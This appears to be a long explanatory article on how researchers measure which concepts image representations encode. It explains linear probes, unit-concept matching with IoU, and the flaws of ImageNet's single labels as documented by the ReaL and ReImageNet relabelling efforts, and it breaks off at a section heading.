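# Measuring what image representations encode beyond a single label per image

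## What it means for a representation to encode a concept

A neural network for images turns each picture into a list of numbers, called its representation. Later parts of the system, such as a classifier, an image search or a language model answering questions about a photograph, work from these numbers instead of the picture. Researchers usually judge a representation by training a simple classifier on it and counting how often the classifier picks the right category name. The images typically come from ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, each labelled with one of 1,000 categories. This test is quick to run and makes models easy to rank, but it covers only one of the many things that people could name in nearly any photograph. Other researchers therefore annotate images with many concepts (objects, parts, materials, textures, colours, kinds of scene) and measure which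 of these a representation contains.

### One photograph, one label

A photograph shows a border collie on a beach, standing on wet sand with a red ball in its mouth and the sea and a grey sky behind it. In a single-label benchmark, the only annotation is "border collie". That leaves out the ball, the sand, the sea, the sky, the colour red and the type of scene, a beach. It also leaves out the dog's ears and tail, the texture of its fur, its position in the frame and the direction it faces.

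A computer stores the photograph, x, as a grid of pixels with three colour values each, which makes 150,528 numbers at a common input size of 224 by 224 pixels. The network passes these numbers through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs, using weights set by training, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the results. The representation at a given layer, f(x), is the list of D numbers that the layer outputs, and each of its D coordinates is called a unit. In a mid-sized vision transformer, a widely used type of image network, D is 768. A vision transformer computes one such vector for every small square patch of the image, plus one for the whole image, so a representation can correspond to the patch of wet sand in the lower left corner or to the full scene.

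The annotations also need to be written as a vector. Given a fixed vocabulary of concepts, the label vector y(x) has a one for each concept that annotators marked as present and a zero for every other. For the collie image, it has ones for dog, ball, sand, sea, sky, red and beach, and zeros for car and kitchen. In *Measuring the Interpretability of Unsupervised Representations via Quantized Reverse Probing*, Laina, Asano and Vedaldi (2022) frame the whole problem as finding out how f(x) relates to y(x). A single-label benchmark fits the same form, with exactly one 1 per image, but many of its zeros are wrong because nobody asked about the other concepts, such as sand in the collie image.

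### Three meanings of "encodes"

Saying that a representation encodes sand could mean that sand is decodable from f(x), that some unit of f(x) corresponds to sand, or that adding or removing sand changes f(x) in the expected way. Each of these claims needs its own experiment, and one can be true without the others.

Decodability is the easiest to test. Researchers collect images with and without sand, keep the network's weights fixed, and train a linear classifier that answers "sand" whenever w·f(x) + b > 0, where w is a list of D weights and b is a constant. They then score this classifier, called a forward probe, on images it was not trained on. The restriction to a linear rule matters because, as Laina and colleagues point out, no representation can hold more information about the labels than the raw pixels do, so with an unlimited decoder the best representation would be the image itself.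 Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) give a biological example in *Use and usability*: the signal leaving the retina already contains the identity of the object in view, but only later processing puts it into a form that a linear decoder can read. "Decodable" is therefore short for "easily decodable", and what counts as easy is a convention.

A claim about a unit is more specific. It holds if one coordinate of f(x) is high on images with sand and low on the rest, which we can test by comparing the images where the unit is active with the images that annotators marked. A probe can succeed even when no single unit tracks sand, because it can combine all 768 coordinates. For example, suppose we replace every representation r with Qr, where Q is a rotation of the D-dimensional space. A probe with weights Qw gives the same outputs as the original probe with weights w, since (Qw)·(Qr) = w·r, so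 everything that was linearly decodable still is. But each new coordinate is a mixture of the old ones. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) applied a random rotation to one layer of a scene classifier, and the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%.

People also make this kind of claim about a direction, meaning a fixed weighted sum of units. A successful linear probe is itself a direction, so if researchers can use the labels to choose the direction, the claim means only that the concept is decodable. It means more than that only when the direction comes from another source, such as a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns without labels to rewrite a representation as a combination of a few features drawn from a large set. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*,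 matched such features to human annotations and found that they fell well short of linear probes on the same representations. Much of what was decodable had no small group of features dedicated to it.

Neither test rules out that a unit is responding to something that often appears alongside the concept. Sand tends to appear with sea and a wide sky, so a unit that responds to horizons will seem to detect sand fairly well on ordinary photographs. Ruling this out requires changing the sand and nothing else. Klotz and colleagues made this kind of change with an image-editing model, creating pairs of images in which, for example, a bird's breast goes from plain to spotted while the bird, its pose and the background stay the same. They then checked whether the features matched to "spotted" activated. For one type of autoencoder on bird images, larger feature sets matched the annotations better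 but responded much worse to the edits.

Testing a network with controlled changes to its images is not a new idea. Aubry and Russell (2015), in *Understanding deep features with computer-generated imagery*, rendered images in which they controlled every factor, and split the representation into one part per factor plus a remainder:

f(x) − mean = F₁(θ₁) + … + F_N(θ_N) + Δ

Here θ_k is the setting of factor k (a position, a colour, a viewpoint), F_k is the average centred representation at that setting, and Δ is the part the factors do not explain separately. When the factors are sampled independently, the variances of the parts add up to the total, so each factor's share can be given as a percentage. For a black rectangle on a white background in AlexNet, an early image classifier, position accounted for 49.8% of the variance at the last convolutional stage and the rectangle's proportions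 for 9.5%. Two layers later, the shares were 33.9% and 37.0%. These shares measure how much the representation varies with each factor, and a concept with a tiny share could still be perfectly decodable.

### What a successful probe may be reading

Probes are by far the most common of these tests, so it matters what a successful probe shows. Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026), in *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, collected images of 708 kinds of object with a usual colour, such as bananas, and trained probes to predict that colour from ten options. They tested each probe on kinds of object it had not been trained on. With the largest DINOv2 network, accuracy was 80.6% on colour images. When the researchers converted the images to greyscale and evened out the brightness, accuracy fell to 48.0%, still far above the 14% from always guessing the most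 common colour.

A colour probe that predicts yellow for a grey banana must be using something other than the colour of the pixels, and this seems to be partly the identity of the object. In the later layers of four of the five networks that Chen and colleagues compared, the colour probe's prediction matched the usual colour of the object predicted by a second probe in roughly 55–65% of cases. So when yellow is decodable, the representation may encode the colour of the pixels, or it may encode "banana", which the probe can associate with yellow because bananas are usually yellow.

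Neuroscientists have already debated whether decoding information from brain activity shows that the activity represents it. *Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) argues against this inference, which it calls the decoder's dictum, mainly because researchers rarely know which information the classifier uses. For example, classifiers can decode the orientation of a striped pattern from brain scans, although the scans seem too coarse to resolve the columns of cells that code for orientation. There are several competing explanations, and some of them attribute the decoding to biases in the data that the brain itself may not use.

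A representation can also contain information that the rest of the network does not use. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a vision transformer that had learned to count black shapes. In its final layers, a probe could read the total count from a patch containing a single shape with over 90% accuracy. Yet when they replaced that patch's representation with one from an image with a different count, the network's answer stayed the same. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count poorly from such patches, but swapping their representations changed the answer from one to two. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey, likewise warns that high probe accuracy does not imply causal relevance.

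Most scoring methods for image representations leave this question of use aside. They measure what is in the numbers.

### Why a high category score settles none of this

High accuracy on dog breeds shows that breed can be decoded from a representation, but it is almost no evidence of whether the representation also encodes the sand in a photo of a dog on a beach. Two networks could classify breeds equally accurately even if one maps every border collie to the same point, discarding the beach, and the other preserves the beach in full.

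Something close to the first case occurs in supervised contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar representations to images with the same label. This training can end in class collapse, which *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) defines as zero variance within a class. According to *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (2023), networks trained this way can pick up the features of subclasses early on and then unlearn them. The second case also occurs. Linear probes could read an object's location, size and orientation from the networks in *Category-orthogonal object features guide information processing in recurrent neural networks* (2021), even though those networks were trained only to sort objects into 20 categories, which they did with 81.2% accuracy.

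In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained networks to classify artificial images by shape, texture or colour alone. The two properties irrelevant to the task became harder to decode than before training, but could still be decoded above chance. In an AlexNet with random weights, colour was already perfectly decodable from the last convolutional layer. A good probe score is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned a concept, unless it is compared with the same probe's score on an untrained copy.

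Accuracy also does not show what individual units encode, since the rotation described earlier does not change it. It also does not measure how a representation responds when an image changes, because a benchmark of unrelated photographs does not include edited versions of the same picture. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example, in which two toy networks draw exactly the same picture of a skull but have dramatically different internal representations. The networks are tiny and each produces a single image, so the example shows that such a difference is possible but not how common it is.

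What a representation encodes also depends on how the network was trained. In supervised training, people label each image and the network's weights are adjusted until its output matches the label. In self-supervised training, the target comes from the images themselves. For example, the network might have to fill in hidden patches or produce similar representations for two crops of one photograph. Weakly supervised training falls between the two and uses text found with the image, such as captions. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) reports that self-supervised networks have caught up with the others on ImageNet, where scores have levelled off, but that large differences remain on tasks that need a correct answer for each region of the image. *Seeing What Tastes Good* (2025) suggests that category labels do harm, because a network trained on ImageNet labels did worse on human-like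 attributes of objects than a self-supervised one. The two networks also had different architectures, so the labels may not be the whole reason.

### Scoring a match between two sets of images

We can test whether a unit corresponds to a concept by comparing two sets of images. Set A contains the images on which the unit is active, meaning that its activation exceeds a chosen threshold. Set C contains the images annotated as containing the concept. Four measures are standard for this comparison.

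Precision is the share of images in A, where the unit is active, that are also in C, where the concept is present. Recall is the share of images in C that are also in A. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low whenever either is low. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of images in both sets divided by the number in at least one.

If a unit is active on 100 of 10,000 images, sand is present in 200, and 80 images are in both sets, the union has 100 + 200 − 80 = 220 images.

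| Measure | Formula | Sand example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | \|A ∩ C\| / \|A\| | 80 / 100 = 0.80 |
| Recall | \|A ∩ C\| / \|C\| | 80 / 200 = 0.40 |
| F1 | 2\|A ∩ C\| / (\|A\| + \|C\|) | 160 / 300 = 0.53 |
| IoU | \|A ∩ C\| / \|A ∪ C\| | 80 / 220 = 0.36 |

When the unit is active, the image contains sand four times out of five, but the unit is inactive on most images that contain sand. Its IoU of 0.36 is far above chance, since two unrelated sets of these sizes would share about two images and have an IoU below 0.01. Accuracy would be useless here because most images contain no sand. The unit agrees with the annotation on 9,860 images, or 98.6%, but a unit that was never active would agree on 98.0%.

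F1 and IoU always put units in the same order for a given concept, because F1 = 2·IoU / (1 + IoU). Precision and recall on their own can mislead, as a small example from Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, makes plain. Six images show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a unit is active on the first three. The right name for it is "pet". But "animal" has perfect precision too, since every active image shows an animal, and "dog" has perfect recall, since the unit is active on every dog. Only "pet" has an IoU of 1; "dog" gets 0.67 and "animal" 0.5. (Readers who go to the original should note that Oikarinen and colleagues swap the two names, because they treat the concept as the prediction and the unit's activity as the truth. F1 and IoU come out the same either way.)

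The same formulas work for a probe, where A is the set of images the probe classifies as positive. They also work for pixels instead of images if annotators have outlined each concept.

### Directions of measurement

One can start from a unit and search the vocabulary for the concept that fits it best, which gives each unit a name and a score. This is the most direct way to find out what a particular number in the representation stands for, but it will not reveal a concept spread thinly over many units.

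Another approach uses the whole representation to predict each concept with its own forward probe. This detects concepts that are spread across the representation and gives one score per concept. But it treats the concepts separately, and Laina and colleagues describe a case where this fails. Suppose a representation places red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles in four tight clusters, with the two red clusters at opposite corners. No straight line separates red from blue, so the colour probe does no better than chance, even though the representation separates the four kinds of image perfectly.

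They address this by predicting the representation from the concepts. They group the representations into clusters and train a reverse probe to predict an image's cluster from its full label vector. The score is based on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In the example, "red" and "square" together identify the cluster exactly. Similarly, if photographs of dogs on beaches form a cluster, neither "dog" nor "sand" is enough to identify it, but the two together may be.

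## What one label per image leaves out

All of these methods compare a representation with a label vector, so mistakes in the vector cause mistakes in the score. In ImageNet, many of the zeros and some of the ones are wrong, largely because of how the dataset's creators collected the images. Several teams have since relabelled some or all of the validation set, the 50,000 images researchers usually test their models on. The teams disagree about much, including how many of the images need more than one label.

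### A search term and a yes-or-no question

ImageNet took its categories, usually called classes, from WordNet, a database that groups English nouns into sets of synonyms and arranges the sets in a hierarchy, so that "whippet" comes under "dog". For each class, ImageNet searched several search engines for its synonyms, in several languages, and also with the name of the parent added ("whippet dog"). Every image that a search returned got the class searched for as its proposed label.

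They then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to check these labels. Each worker saw a description of one class, links to Wikipedia and a grid of images, and selected every image that contained an object of that class. An image entered the dataset if a convincing majority of workers selected it. In *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) trace many of the dataset's faults to this checking step. The workers never chose between labels, did not know what the other classes were, and were told to ignore clutter.

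The procedure required little work from each worker. *Crowdsourcing in Computer Vision* (2016) explains that a search for "violin" already indicates what the images are likely to contain, so workers can check for a single concept instead of annotating each image from scratch. The paper's example also includes "orchestra" as a possible search term. If a photograph of an orchestra is labeled "violin", the label is correct but leaves out nearly everything else in the picture.

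*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers of an annual competition picked the 1,000 classes that most researchers now mean by "ImageNet". Their main rule was that no class could be an ancestor of another in WordNet, so "dog" could not appear alongside "whippet". In the competition's separate object detection task, annotators checked every test image for all the target classes, but that task had only 200 classes and used different photographs.

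### Missing objects, duplicate classes and wrong labels

Kisel, Volkov and colleagues found objects from at least 11 other classes in an ImageNet photograph labeled "computer mouse", including a keyboard, a monitor, a printer, an iPod and a desk (*Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, 2024). Most images are less crowded, but some classes usually appear together. In the new labels collected by Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (*Are we done with ImageNet?*, 2020), 87% of the "desktop computer" images also contain a monitor and 78% contain a keyboard. Tsipras and colleagues attribute this overlap to the choice of classes as well as to stray objects, since a list with separate classes for "car wheel" and "race car" is bound to produce images that need both labels.

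The rule about ancestors did not keep the classes apart either. ImageNet has separate classes for "sunglasses" and "sunglass". WordNet defines a sunglass as a convex lens that focuses the sun's rays to start a fire, but this meaning got lost during collection, and both classes now consist of pictures of dark glasses. "Laptop" and "notebook" are another pair. When Kisel and colleagues ran OpenCLIP, a model that matches images to text, on the "laptop" training images, it assigned 44.6% of them to "notebook" and 35.8% to "laptop". Some classes contain others in ordinary usage. A "tusker" is any animal with visible tusks, so most photographs of African elephants fit both that class and "African elephant". Kisel and colleagues list 151 classes with problems of this kind.

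The label can also miss the main object. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a picture labeled "picket fence" because there is one in the background, although a groom and a gown are in the foreground. Tsipras and colleagues measured how often this happens. They took 10,000 validation images, ten per class, and collected about 14 possible labels for each from the original label and the top five guesses of ten models. One group of workers judged each label on its own, as in the original procedure. A new group then saw the most plausible labels side by side, picked one for each distinct object, and said which object was the main one.

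Tsipras and colleagues found 2,156 images with objects from more than one class. In 650 of these, most workers chose a main object other than the one in the ImageNet label. The models they tested still predicted the ImageNet label on these images far more often than a random choice among the objects would. For example, people looking at a soldier in a pickelhaube, a spiked helmet, tend to name the military uniform, while the models predict "pickelhaube". Tsipras and colleagues suggest that the models have learned a quirk of the dataset, where "pickelhaube" pictures often include uniforms but "military uniform" pictures rarely include the helmet. If so, part of a model's accuracy reflects how people assembled ImageNet, and a probe trained on these labels could benefit in the same way.

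The first group's answers show how weak the original check was. For nearly 40% of images, workers accepted another label at least as often as the ImageNet one. This is partly because some images contain several objects, but workers often accepted as many as ten classes even for images they thought showed only one. They accepted far fewer when they saw the labels together. This suggests that for similar classes, the label effectively came from the search engine and workers rarely corrected it.

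The results can be very bad for animals that few people can tell apart. Kisel and colleagues hired an expert to check four classes of weasel-like animals, and only one of the 50 validation images of "black-footed ferret" turned out to show a black-footed ferret. Most of the others showed domestic ferrets, which have no class. (They chose these four classes because the labels were poor, so this is not a typical error rate.)

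### ReaL: asking about several labels at once

In 2020, Beyer and colleagues relabelled the ImageNet validation set and called the result ReaL, for "Reassessed Labels". They wanted raters to see competing labels together, but raters can't consider 1,000 classes for every image, so the team first needed a short list of candidates.

They began with 19 image models that differed in design, training method and training data. The candidates for an image were its original label, each model's top guess, and any other classes that a model scored highly enough. This produced an average of 13 candidates per image. To reduce this number, five computer vision experts labelled 256 images by hand, and the team searched all subsets of the models for the one with the highest precision among those that found over 97% of the experts' labels. The chosen subset had six models and produced an average of 7.4 candidates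 per image, with a recall of 97.1% and a precision of 28.3%. Low precision is acceptable at this stage because people will remove the wrong candidates but cannot add labels that are missing from the list.

Next, the team kept the original label, without human review, for every image on which all the models agreed with it. Crowdsourced raters reviewed the remaining 24,889 images, seeing one image at a time with up to eight candidate labels. If an image had more candidates, the team divided them among several tasks, which made 37,988 tasks in total. Five raters did each task. For each label, they answered "yes" if they were 95% sure it was present, "no" if they were 95% sure it was absent, and "maybe" otherwise.

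Raters differ in how careful they are, so the team combined their answers with a method by Dawid and Skene that estimates each rater's error rates from the answers themselves. Suppose a share π of the candidate labels are truly present. If rater r gives the answer a_r, the odds that a particular label is present are

odds(present) = π / (1 − π) × ∏ᵣ P(a_r | present) / P(a_r | absent)

where the product runs over all raters who judged the label. A rater who says "yes" to 90% of present labels and 10% of absent ones multiplies the odds by 9 with each "yes". One who says "yes" to 90% of present labels but also 60% of absent ones multiplies them by only 1.5. Nobody knows these rates in advance. The usual way to find them is to start from a rough guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote, estimate every rater's rates from that guess, use the rates to improve the guess, and repeat until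 the numbers settle.

For animals, the team also counted the original ImageNet label as a sixth rater's answer, because those labels partly draw on expert websites and ordinary raters are often unsure about species. Simple majority voting did worse than the full method, with a precision of 90.8% but a recall of only 71.8% against the experts' labels.

ReaL has 57,553 labels on 46,837 images. The remaining 3,163 images ended up with no label at all, and the team dropped them.

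ReaL's biggest weakness is probably the step that saved the most work, which was to keep only the original label when all the models agreed with it. This step settled the labels for 25,111 images, just over half of the validation set. The original label is very likely correct in these cases, but it may not be the only correct one. If every model predicts "border collie" for a collie on a beach, the image keeps one label, although "seashore" is also an ImageNet class. The agreement between models also isn't independent evidence, since most such models learned from ImageNet's own labels and, as the pickelhaube example suggests, can learn which of several objects those labels tend to name.

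### ReImageNet: trained annotators and boxes

*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) describes ReImageNet, the most thorough relabelling so far. It covers all 50,000 validation images, including those that ReaL skipped.

The team trained seven annotators of its own instead of using a crowd. It divided the 1,000 classes into 97 groups of related classes, so that annotators would only have to keep a few classes in mind and would see easily confused ones together. The median group has seven classes, and the largest, birds, has 59.

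Before labelling anything, an annotator looked through the images of each class in a group and wrote a definition based on what they showed. This reverses the original procedure, in which workers started from a name and definition and checked the images against them. For instance, the class "ear, spike, capitulum" should contain heads of grain according to WordNet, but nearly all of its images show corn, on the cob or in some other form. Annotators recorded their definitions in a shared table and settled doubtful cases with the researchers in a group chat.

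For each image, the annotators then drew a box around every relevant object and gave each box one or more labels. A woollen cardigan, for example, got both "cardigan" and "wool". A detector suggested up to five boxes, and OpenCLIP suggested 20 classes for the image as a whole, with example pictures of each. Annotators could accept, change or ignore these suggestions. If one class contained another, annotators chose the narrower one and the software added the broader one, so a box labelled "agaric" also got the label "mushroom". For near-synonyms such as "laptop" and "notebook", annotators picked one name and the team treated the two as equivalent in scoring.

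At first, the team asked for every visible object. This led annotators to zoom in and label things like a sock a few dozen pixels high, which they could recognise only from its surroundings, and the labels came to depend on how hard each person looked. The team therefore changed the rule to cover only objects that stand out on first viewing, roughly what a person notices within five seconds. Other questions came up during the work, such as whether a toy gun is a gun or whether a television seen in a mirror counts. The team dealt with these by adding five optional attributes for objects:

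| Attribute | When annotators used it |
|---|---|
| Rendition | The object is a toy, drawing, sculpture or other likeness |
| Reflection | The object appears in a mirror or on water |
| Text-recognition | People can identify the object only by reading text in the image |
| Crowd | One box covers five or more objects of the same class |
| Dominant | People notice the object immediately, whatever its size |

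In the finished labels, 16,666 images (33.3%) have more than one label and 1,886 (3.8%) contain no ImageNet object. The original label is wrong for about 12% of images, including the 3.8% with no ImageNet object. Only 28,685 images (57%) have a single label, and it matches the original.

Volkov and colleagues then scored ten models on the 48,114 images with at least one valid label. Under the new labels, they counted a prediction as correct if it matched any of them. A selection of the results:

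| Model | Type | Accuracy, original labels | Accuracy, new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | Supervised on ImageNet | 91.33% | 91.38% |
| EfficientNet-L2 | Supervised on ImageNet | 89.82% | 90.52% |
| DINOv3 | Self-supervised, class taken from nearest neighbours | 86.49% | 87.69% |
| SigLIP 2 | Trained on images with text | 85.82% | 88.43% |
| GPT-5.4 | Multimodal language model | 72.54% | 77.64% |
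| Qwen3-VL | Multimodal language model | 70.95% | 77.04% |

The multimodal language models, which take both images and text as input, gained 5 to 6 percentage points, while the models trained on ImageNet's labels gained about 1 point or less. EVA-02's score stayed about the same. The new scoring accepts more answers, so a model can only gain on images whose original label was right. EVA-02 must therefore have lost about as much as it gained, by predicting the same wrong label on images whose original label was wrong. It had probably learned ImageNet's labelling habits, including the mistakes.

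The annotators' choices also affect these figures. The annotators all have a European background and are not wildlife experts, although they did a lot of research. For example, they changed "Saharan horned viper" to "sidewinder", an American snake that looks almost identical, after a reverse image search led to a wildlife biologist in Utah. The team has also begun a second round of checks in which annotators see suggestions from multimodal language models. Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that these suggestions may nudge annotators, which could tilt the labels towards such models' answers. However, the team had already seen similar gains when it relabelled only part of the validation set.

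Even with better labels, a model's top guess is most often the largest object in the image. On images with several labels, it matched the largest object 50–59% of the time and the fifth-largest only 8–10%. A classifier that gives one answer per image cannot also report the smaller objects, so the representation could still encode them well.

### How many images need more than one label

Published estimates for the validation set run from about 15% to 40%:

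| Source | Images counted | Share with several labels |
|---|---|---|
| ReaL (Beyer and colleagues) | 46,837 images with a label | 16% |
| ReaL, images sent to raters only | 24,889 | About 29% |
| Shankar and colleagues, main review | 20,000 | 18.2% |
| Smaller sample attributed to Shankar and colleagues | 1,000 | 30.0% |
| Tsipras and colleagues | 10,000 | 21.6% |
| ReImageNet (Volkov and colleagues) | 50,000 | 33.3% |

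Both ReaL figures describe the same 7,443 images. They make up 16% of the images that kept a label and 15% of the full validation set, but nearly 30% of the images the raters saw. The lower figures are best read as minimums because they include the 25,111 images the raters didn't see as if each had only one valid label.

The two figures for Shankar and colleagues appear to come from different samples. Three of the researchers spent three months reviewing the top guesses of 72 models and found more than one correct label on 18.2% of 20,000 validation images. The figure of 30.0% comes from Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, who attribute it to a hand-labelled sample of 1,000 images. This is probably the sample that Shankar and colleagues later used to compare people with models. For that comparison, five people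 labelled 1,000 validation images and 1,000 from ImageNetV2, a newer test set built in the same way. The team then had to review the people's answers too, and added labels to 531 of the 2,000 images.

If that is the source, the jump from 18.2% to 30.0% shows how much reviewers can miss when they rely on models for candidate labels. In the first review, a second object could get a label only if at least one model had ranked it above everything else in the picture. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues found the same kind of gap in *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), where they reviewed every remaining mistake that a few top models made on a multi-label version of ImageNet. Nearly half of the supposed mistakes were valid answers, including some labels that earlier reviewers had missed.

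The teams also differ on what counts as a second label. In ReaL, a pair of dark glasses can be labeled both "sunglass" and "sunglasses", so an image with one object can count as multi-label. Tsipras and colleagues told workers to choose one label per distinct object, so synonyms did not count but a car and its wheel did. ReImageNet counts "wool" as a second label on a cardigan and "mushroom" as one on an agaric. Volkov and colleagues attribute their higher share to having first asked for every visible object, so the 33.3% may partly reflect a rule they later dropped.

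The share of images with several labels also depends on which classes a team includes. Before ReImageNet, the same group relabelled 625 classes for *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), and about 40% of those images had several labels. The share for all 1,000 classes is lower, so it must be lower still for the other 375.

A figure of around a third seems the most reasonable for what a person would notice without searching, since ReImageNet is the only one of these efforts in which people looked at every image. But no single figure is correct, because it depends on how each class is defined and how small an object can be and still count. Kisel and colleagues compared earlier relabelling efforts and found that more than one effort had covered 57.2% of the validation images, but the labels matched on only 33% of the full set.

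### What a complete set of ImageNet labels would still omit

Suppose annotators had labelled every ImageNet object in every picture. The picture of the collie on the beach would have the labels "border collie" and "seashore", and perhaps "sandbar". The red ball would probably have no label, because ImageNet has classes for soccer balls and tennis balls but not for balls in general. The sky and the colour red would have no label either.

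ImageNet's 1,000 classes are mostly things one can point at. Shankar and colleagues count 410 animals, including 118 breeds of dog, and the other 590 classes are mainly objects. A handful of classes name a material (wool, velvet), a part (car wheel, space bar) or a setting (seashore, lakeside), but none is simply a colour. Russakovsky and colleagues report that the organisers removed classes such as "New Zealand beach" in 2011, when they added a task that required a box around each object, because it is hard to say where a beach begins and ends. So even with perfect ImageNet labels, we could not test whether a representation encodes most of the concepts in an ordinary photograph.

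*ImageNet-X* (Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2022) records some of what a single label leaves out for all 50,000 validation images and 12,000 training images. An annotator compared each image with three typical images of its class, the ones a standard classifier had recognised most confidently. The annotator then ticked any of 16 factors on which the image differed, such as pose, background, colour, texture, lighting, size or the presence of a second object, and described the difference in words. For one picture of a cow, the annotator ticked six factors, including background and colour, and wrote "cow in water at the beach".

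The purpose was to explain models' mistakes. For each factor, the team computed

error ratio = (1 − accuracy on images with the factor) / (1 − accuracy on all images)

A ratio of 1 means the factor makes no difference. For a vision transformer with 84% accuracy, the ratios for texture, occlusion and subcategory (an unusual breed or type) were between 2.02 and 2.11, so the model got roughly a third of those images wrong. The pattern was similar across 2,200 models, whether supervised or self-supervised. Some of this pattern may come from bad labels, because the accuracy of the original labels varied across the factors much as the best models' accuracy did.

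These annotations are less useful for finding out what a representation encodes. A tick for "colour" means that the object's colour differs from that in three other images, but doesn't specify the colour. A black cow might get a tick because typical cows are brown, while a black dog gets none because typical dogs of its breed are black. A probe trained on these ticks would have to learn what is unusual for each class rather than how to recognise black. Annotators also ticked pose and background for around 80% of images, since hardly any two photographs share either. The written descriptions contain words like "grass", "trees" and "brown", but annotators wrote only what set the image apart, so a missing word does not mean that the thing is absent.

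ReImageNet's attributes are easier to use because they apply to single objects and have a fixed meaning. They show differences that aren't visible in the overall score. On single-label images, all ten models scored between 1.3 and 9.8 points below their averages on renditions. On objects that people can identify only by reading text, GPT-5.4 scored 9.5 points above its average, while EfficientNetV2, a supervised model that never learned from text, scored 6.7 points below its own. The boxes also let researchers compare an object with the representation of the region it occupies. But there are only five attributes, and none is a colour, material or part. To test whether a unit responds to red or to wood, researchers need images with labels for the red and wooden areas, as in Broden, the dataset used in *Network Dissection*.

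## How model scores change when several labels count

Researchers have mostly used the fuller ImageNet labels to rescore existing classifiers. Some models gain several points and others gain nothing, and these differences indicate what the models learned from training with one label per image. The results also depend on what counts as a correct answer.

### Three scores for one photograph

An ImageNet classifier gives each of the 1,000 classes a score for each image. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images whose highest-scoring class is the original ImageNet label. ReaL accuracy, which Beyer and colleagues introduced along with their new labels, is the share of images whose highest-scoring class is one of the image's valid labels.

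For an image with k valid labels, Anzaku and colleagues proposed taking the model's k highest-ranked classes as its answer and comparing them with those labels. They call this variable top-k prediction because k changes from image to image.

Suppose the photograph of the collie on the beach has the original label "border collie" and three valid labels: "border collie", "seashore" and "sandbar". Three imaginary models would score as follows:

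| The model's three highest classes | Top-1 | ReaL | Valid labels found |
|---|---|---|---|
| border collie, collie, Shetland sheepdog | Correct | Correct | 1 of 3 |
| seashore, border collie, sandbar | Wrong | Correct | 3 of 3 |
| collie, seashore, border collie | Wrong | Wrong | 2 of 3 |

Top-1 accuracy gives credit only to the model that detected just the dog. ReaL accuracy corrects this, but it gives that model the same score as the one that detected everything, because one correct guess is enough however many labels a model misses. A model that failed to detect the beach in every photograph of a dog could still have perfect ReaL accuracy on those photographs.

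Beyer and colleagues also considered a stricter test of whether models' second and third guesses were valid. These were much less accurate than the first guesses, though far better than chance. Models with better first guesses also tended to have better later ones, so the team kept the simpler score as the default. Of the 46,837 images with ReaL labels, 39,394 have only one label, so models have no second label to find in them.

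Variable top-k prediction has its own weakness because it gives the model the number of labels to predict for each image. Nobody knows that number for a new photograph, so the method is useful for studying a classifier but can't be used to label new images.

### Models that guess the label instead of the object

If progress on ImageNet came only from recognising objects better, ReaL accuracy should rise along with top-1 accuracy. Beyer and colleagues sorted their models by top-1 accuracy and fitted a line to each half. Each extra point of top-1 accuracy went with 0.86 extra points of ReaL accuracy in the weaker half, but only 0.51 in the stronger half.

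Some flattening is expected because ReaL accuracy starts several points higher and has less room to grow. A more direct test is to ask how well a model could predict the original label if it recognised every object but knew nothing about ImageNet's labelling patterns. Beyer and colleagues imagined a guesser that picks uniformly at random from an image's valid labels. If an image has n valid labels, including the original one, the guesser picks the original with probability 1/n. Averaging this over the images of a class gives the best accuracy any model could achieve on that class if the choice of original label had been arbitrary.

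For "desktop computer", whose images usually also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, the guesser would score 29.9%. Two of the strongest models at the time, Noisy Student and Assemble-ResNet152, both scored 71.1%, and even VGG16, a much older network, scored 60.0%. The models must have used something that distinguishes pictures labelled "desktop computer" from pictures of the same things labelled "monitor". These figures are rough because each class has only 50 validation images, but the best models also scored higher than the guesser across the 253 ambiguous classes the team examined.

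Some of this is reasonable. Noisy Student scored 97.6% on "convertible", where the guesser would score 73.0%, but the competing labels are mostly "car wheel" and "grille". It makes sense to name the car before its wheels, and people also favor the main object. The models' success on "desktop computer" is harder to defend, because the monitor is often just as prominent.

Beyer and colleagues also found signs of the same tendency during training. When they trained a ResNet-50, a standard mid-sized network, for 900 passes through the training images instead of 90, top-1 accuracy hardly changed (76.0% to 75.9%), but ReaL accuracy fell from 82.5% to 81.6%. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) reports a related pattern across models. Up to 60% of top-1 errors were valid answers under multi-label scoring. The number of such errors rose as models improved and then fell, which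 the paper attributes to stronger models exploiting labelling biases.

By 2020, two models agreed with the ReaL labels more often than ImageNet's original labels did. The original labels have a ReaL accuracy of 90.02%, compared with 90.55% for Noisy Student and 90.54% for BiT-L. BiT-L had some advantage because it was one of the six models used to propose candidate labels to the raters, but Noisy Student was not.

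### Multimodal models gain the most

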